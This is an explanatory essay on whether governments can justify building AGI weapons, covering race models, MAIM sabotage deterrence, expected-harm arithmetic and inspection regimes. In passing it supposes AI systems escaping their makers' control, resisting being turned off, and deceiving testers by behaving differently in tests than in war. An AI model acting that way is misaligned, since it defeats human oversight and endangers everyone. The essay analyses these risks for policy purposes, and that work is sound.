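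*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, counts any AGI that serves less than all of humanity as weaponised. By that definition, even a company's AGI for selling insurance is a weapon, which leaves almost no other AGI to compare AGI weapons with. A narrower definition is more useful because building an AGI mainly to harm people adds to the risks AGI already poses.

Building an AGI as a weapon may add risk through both its training and its access to weapons. Suppose a civilian AGI has a 1% chance of escaping control and would then do 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 1 unit. Suppose weapons training raises the chance to 1.5%, and access to missiles and military networks raises the harm to 400 units. The expected harm is then 6 units. If the training made no difference, it would still be 4. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the case doesn't depend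 entirely on the experiments with flawed code. A sceptic could answer that a civilian AGI might run the power grid, which is also dangerous, and that an army could keep its AGI away from the missiles. Both points are true, and the added risk from access is a good reason for an army to keep them apart.

Some weapons can also do harm when nobody is using them, so they shouldn't be judged only by their use. A tank is harmless in storage, but anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk although nobody had used it. An AGI weapon would be more like anthrax, because it could do harm during training or while held in reserve for a war. If every AGI carries this risk, as sceptics argue, that is a reason to worry about civilian AGI as well, and it does little to make the weapon more acceptable.

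## The case that building AGI weapons can be justified

A government that acknowledged all these dangers might still think it would be worse off without an AGI weapon. Supporters of the weapon could argue that it might keep soldiers alive, that it might stop an enemy from attacking or from getting such a weapon first, and that refusing to build it might only leave the work to people who care less about safety.

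### Keeping soldiers out of danger

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended drones in 2010 with what he called the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, a commander who orders a soldier to do something good must not expose him to a risk of death that the task doesn't require, as long as the safer method is just and doesn't make the world worse. If a patrol and a drone could find out equally well what the man with the long object is carrying, the commander should send the drone. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe for the warrior's better protection".

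An AGI weapon could look like the next step, since it might replace pilots, tank crews and even the staff officers whose headquarters an enemy would bomb. Strawser's work is awkward support for this argument, because in a paper with Purves and Jenkins he objects even to autonomous weapons that never make mistakes. But Simpson and Müller (2015) extend the concern with risk to autonomous weapons. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, they argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some killer robots would.

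This test would probably be harder for an AGI weapon to pass. A drone that is as accurate as a pilot removes the pilot's risk without adding to anyone else's. An AGI weapon would remove risk from soldiers, but if its makers might lose control of it, it would expose people outside the war to some risk. It could therefore violate Strawser's condition that the safer method must not make the world worse.

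The principle also requires a good goal. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) points out that a duty to protect soldiers is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust goal. A country waging an unjust invasion could protect its soldiers better by not sending them.

### Fear of a rival

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee the analysis he had written with Joel Predd at RAND, an American research organisation. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers. The five problems are:

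1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly provide a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't retaliate.
2. **Systemic shifts.** It might change what wins wars, for example by making it easier to find forces than to hide them.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** It might teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons.
4. **Artificial entities.** It might act independently and resist attempts to turn it off.
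5. **Instability.** The race to build it, or mistaken beliefs about who is winning, might start a war.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are reasons to want AGI before a rival has it, but rushing makes loss of control and war by miscalculation more likely. Mitre made a similar point in a June talk, saying that progress on one problem could worsen another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). In a video accompanying his testimony, he advised officials to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to plan for China getting ahead and for losing control of an AGI. This advice supports research and preparation more clearly than it supports building the weapon.

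American officials have been less cautious. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, on a "duty to promote American technological leadership". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's more recent claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In July 2025 the White House had published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and days later China published one that called for international cooperation.

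Neither plan is good evidence of what its government would do with an AGI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of AI arms control, argues that China is behind in important areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to beat China might prompt it to start racing.

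Even if a rival does get an AGI weapon, it's unclear that having one too would deter an attack. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the size of the prize, V, that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is what the attacker loses by attacking, whatever the outcome. Suppose D is 100 and I is 5. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, a prize of about 17 is enough to justify it. If it has a 10% chance, the prize has to be 950. Hidden submarines make a first strike so unattractive because they lower its chance of success.

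The paper argues that an AGI race has no equivalent of those submarines. It assumes that the first country to control an AGI will dominate every other country completely and so need not fear retaliation. A country that holds back would still suffer if the leader's AGI escaped.

According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If so, a country's existing submarines would still deter a rival that had an AGI weapon, and the country would have less need for one of its own.

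### Leaving the field to others

The founders of defence companies often argue that a country gains nothing by refusing on moral grounds to build AI weapons. Alex Karp, a co-founder of Palantir, wrote in the New York Times in 2023 that America's adversaries would not pause to debate whether to develop military AI. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, has asked what moral high ground there is in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. Both men sell weapons or military software and so benefit if people believe them, but their arguments may still be right.

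The argument is stronger for a country than for an engineer who thinks someone else would take her job. A country that refuses might have to live under whatever weapon its enemies build. But the argument works only if the scrupulous country stays ahead and keeps its scruples. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, note that a Chinese company's model had matched recent American ones, and conclude that the rational American response is collaboration. If rivals can catch up that quickly, building first gives a country only a short lead. Pressure can also weaken scruples, as when Google cited global competition while removing its exclusions for weapons.

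### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also think voluntary restraint is futile, but they propose a way to stop a rival without beating it to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and it is supposed to work like this:

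1. A state learns that a rival is trying to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate everyone else.
2. The state concludes that its survival is at risk whether the rival controls the system or loses control of it.
3. It threatens to disrupt the project. If the rival continues, it can move from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and eventually to attacks on other targets.
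4. The rival expects this and gives up its attempt at dominance.
5. Each side uses the threat to demand inspections, so that neither has to rely only on spies.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that a state should treat fully autonomous AI research as a trigger for sabotage. They argue that the threat of sabotage is credible because data centres are huge, hot, expensive and hard to put underground. Unlike nuclear deterrence, this strategy relies on attacking before the danger arrives. They regard such an attack as proportionate self-defence because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor.

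*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with most of them. AI companies automate their research gradually, so a rival could approach the threshold for sabotage in small steps without ever clearly crossing it. Sabotage might also only cause delay. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Finally, a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it is supposed to get those inspections by making the threat.

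Researchers at RAND worry more that the threat could start a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published their critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the proposal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He quotes the earlier critique's warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Better defences might not help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

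Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states in an AI race would be tempted to attack each other anyway, and that stating limits and responding gradually would make those attacks less likely. They also think deterrence can work without precise red lines. This reasonably answers some of the criticism, but it doesn't help much with intelligence failures. A state acting on bad evidence might bomb a data centre that seems to be designing a superweapon but is actually designing drugs, and so attack someone who was not attacking it.

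The proposal also gives less support to building an AGI weapon than it may seem to. A government that can stop its rival's project by threatening sabotage has less reason to build a weapon of its own. If the threat doesn't work, the government still has to decide whether to race.

### Why a race can make everyone careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that decision. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

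Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

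s = µ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals make the teams more reckless because each is less likely to win, and so worries less about the consequences of its own carelessness.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader has to cut its safety level, s, until the second team would gain nothing by taking even more risk. If the leader is ahead by Δ, this happens at s = Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.1 would choose a safety level of 0.1 and accept a 90% chance of disaster. Knowledge is dangerous in the model because teams that learn they are nearly level take extreme risks.

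For µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The percentages depend on invented units and on the assumption that one winner takes everything, so they are not forecasts. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI has no such clear finishing line. Adding teams can also make a disaster less likely in the model. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a very capable team is likely to win and doesn't need to take risks.

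The model only partly supports building AGI weapons for fear of leaving the field to others. A scrupulous country that joins the race also adds a competitor. When teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. But a country with a long lead can take more care, which supports those who want the United States to stay well ahead of China. They would need to show that the lead is long, that it will last, and that the leader would really use it to improve safety.

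The model also makes it harder to accept Sarah Kreps's more optimistic view of racing, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks that unrestrained competition invites disaster. Knowing who is ahead might prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but it could also reveal that the race is close.

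### Expected lives saved and lost

An invented example shows how small a risk of losing control could cancel the benefit of an AGI weapon. Suppose the weapon makes a war that would kill 10 million people one percentage point less likely. On average, that saves 0.01 × 10 million = 100,000 lives. Suppose building it also adds a probability p that its makers will lose control of it and it will kill all 8 billion people. The two effects cancel when

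p = 100,000/8,000,000,000 = 1/80,000.

If the added risk is any higher, building the weapon kills more people than it saves on average, even without counting future generations. If the weapon's only benefit were saving 5,000 soldiers, the limit would be much lower, at 1 in 1.6 million.

For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues mention a limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set when scientists on the atomic bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. A risk of 1 in 80,000 is about four times his limit.

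One objection to the example is that rivals may create the risk anyway. Suppose a rival's careless project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and a more careful project at home has a 1 in 20,000 chance. If building at home makes the rival stop, the total risk falls by 1 in 20,000, which saves another 400,000 lives on average. If both projects continue, the total risk rises by about 1 in 20,000, which kills 400,000 people on average, four times as many as the weapon saves by preventing war. So the government has to show both that the rival is careless and that its own project would replace the rival's.

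The probabilities are also unknown and hard to estimate by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 80,000 trials, engineers would need about 240,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble a real war, and the weapon would have to behave the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if its makers have trained it to deceive. The benefit is just as uncertain, because nobody can measure whether an AGI weapon would make a war one percentage point less likely, and it might make the war more likely.

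Some people think decisions shouldn't depend on very small chances of enormous harm. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, which would remove the risk from this example and leave only the benefit. But small risks add up. If ten countries each ran a 1 in 80,000 risk every year for 50 years, the total risk would be about 1 in 160.

The risk may not be small. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, which is 4,000 times the break-even figure. The survey was about AI in general and the respondents were guessing, but someone who takes their guesses seriously can't dismiss the danger as remote.

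### What a government would have to show

Just war theory's tests of necessity, last resort and proportionality apply to fighting, not to building weapons. But if building an AGI weapon could itself kill people in neutral countries, a government should have to meet similar tests before building one.

To show necessity, a government would need good evidence that a rival was close to an AGI weapon, that its own weapon would remove the threat, and that nothing less dangerous would. RAND researchers have suggested several alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each hardens its power grid and spreads out its data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster however the technology develops,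 instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. According to another RAND paper, a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding AI-caused disruption.

These proposals also rest on forecasts, and they would offer little reassurance if a rival suddenly had a weapon that could disable every submarine. But a government can't claim that an AGI weapon is necessary until it has explained why these proposals would fail. It would also have to keep checking whether the threat is still real, since such a fear can become outdated, as the fear of a German atomic bomb did.

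The last-resort test is difficult to apply because an AGI weapon would take time to build, and a government that waited until every alternative had failed might be too late. A fairer version would allow defensive research while the government seriously pursued an agreement, but forbid training or deploying the weapon unless that effort had failed. Offering terms that the other side was certain to refuse would not count as seriously pursuing an agreement.

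To show proportionality, a government would have to count the harm the weapon might do to everyone, including foreigners, and the harm from any war it might provoke. Other countries may fear that the first state with powerful AI would use it to destroy them, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". A country with that fear might attack before the weapon was ready. In the invented example, if this raised the chance of the war by one percentage point, it would cancel the whole benefit, even without any loss of control.

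### Agreements that inspectors can check

Whether an agreement is a real alternative depends partly on how states rank the possible outcomes. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by competing whatever the other does. In this game, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes other researchers' view that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The paper argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

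The greater the danger of losing control, the more the race looks like a trust dilemma, because winning is worth less if the winner may die too. Inspections could then give each country confidence that the others are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections would also need a penalty for cheating. If a country gains nine times as much from cheating successfully as it loses from being caught, inspectors must catch cheating at least 90% of the time to deter it. A heavier penalty lowers the detection rate they need. This is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja regard the threat of sabotage as a route to agreements and not only a substitute for them.

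Inspections depend as much on what inspectors look for as on how often they find it. The National Institute for Public Policy objects that governments can't count and cap AI as they do missiles, because it is a general-purpose capability. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans only AGI weapons, since a country could keep a civilian AGI and secretly retrain it for war. Retraining a model usually takes far less computing power than creating it. But inspectors can count the chips and data centres used to create the most capable models. MIRI therefore favours limits on creating such models, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

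Such limits have a serious drawback, because they would also delay civilian uses of AI, such as finding new drugs. They would become harder to enforce if engineers learned to build an AGI with fewer chips, or if a country had hidden some chips before the counting began. And if the agreement collapsed while the countries were nearly level, each would know from the inspections how close the race was, which is the most dangerous situation in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

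No government has shown that it could verify an agreement like this or control an AGI weapon. If inspections failed, a country could fall behind a rival that cheated, but an AGI weapon that escaped could harm every country. Governments therefore have good reason to test inspections on each other's data centres before either side has an AGI it could retrain in secret.
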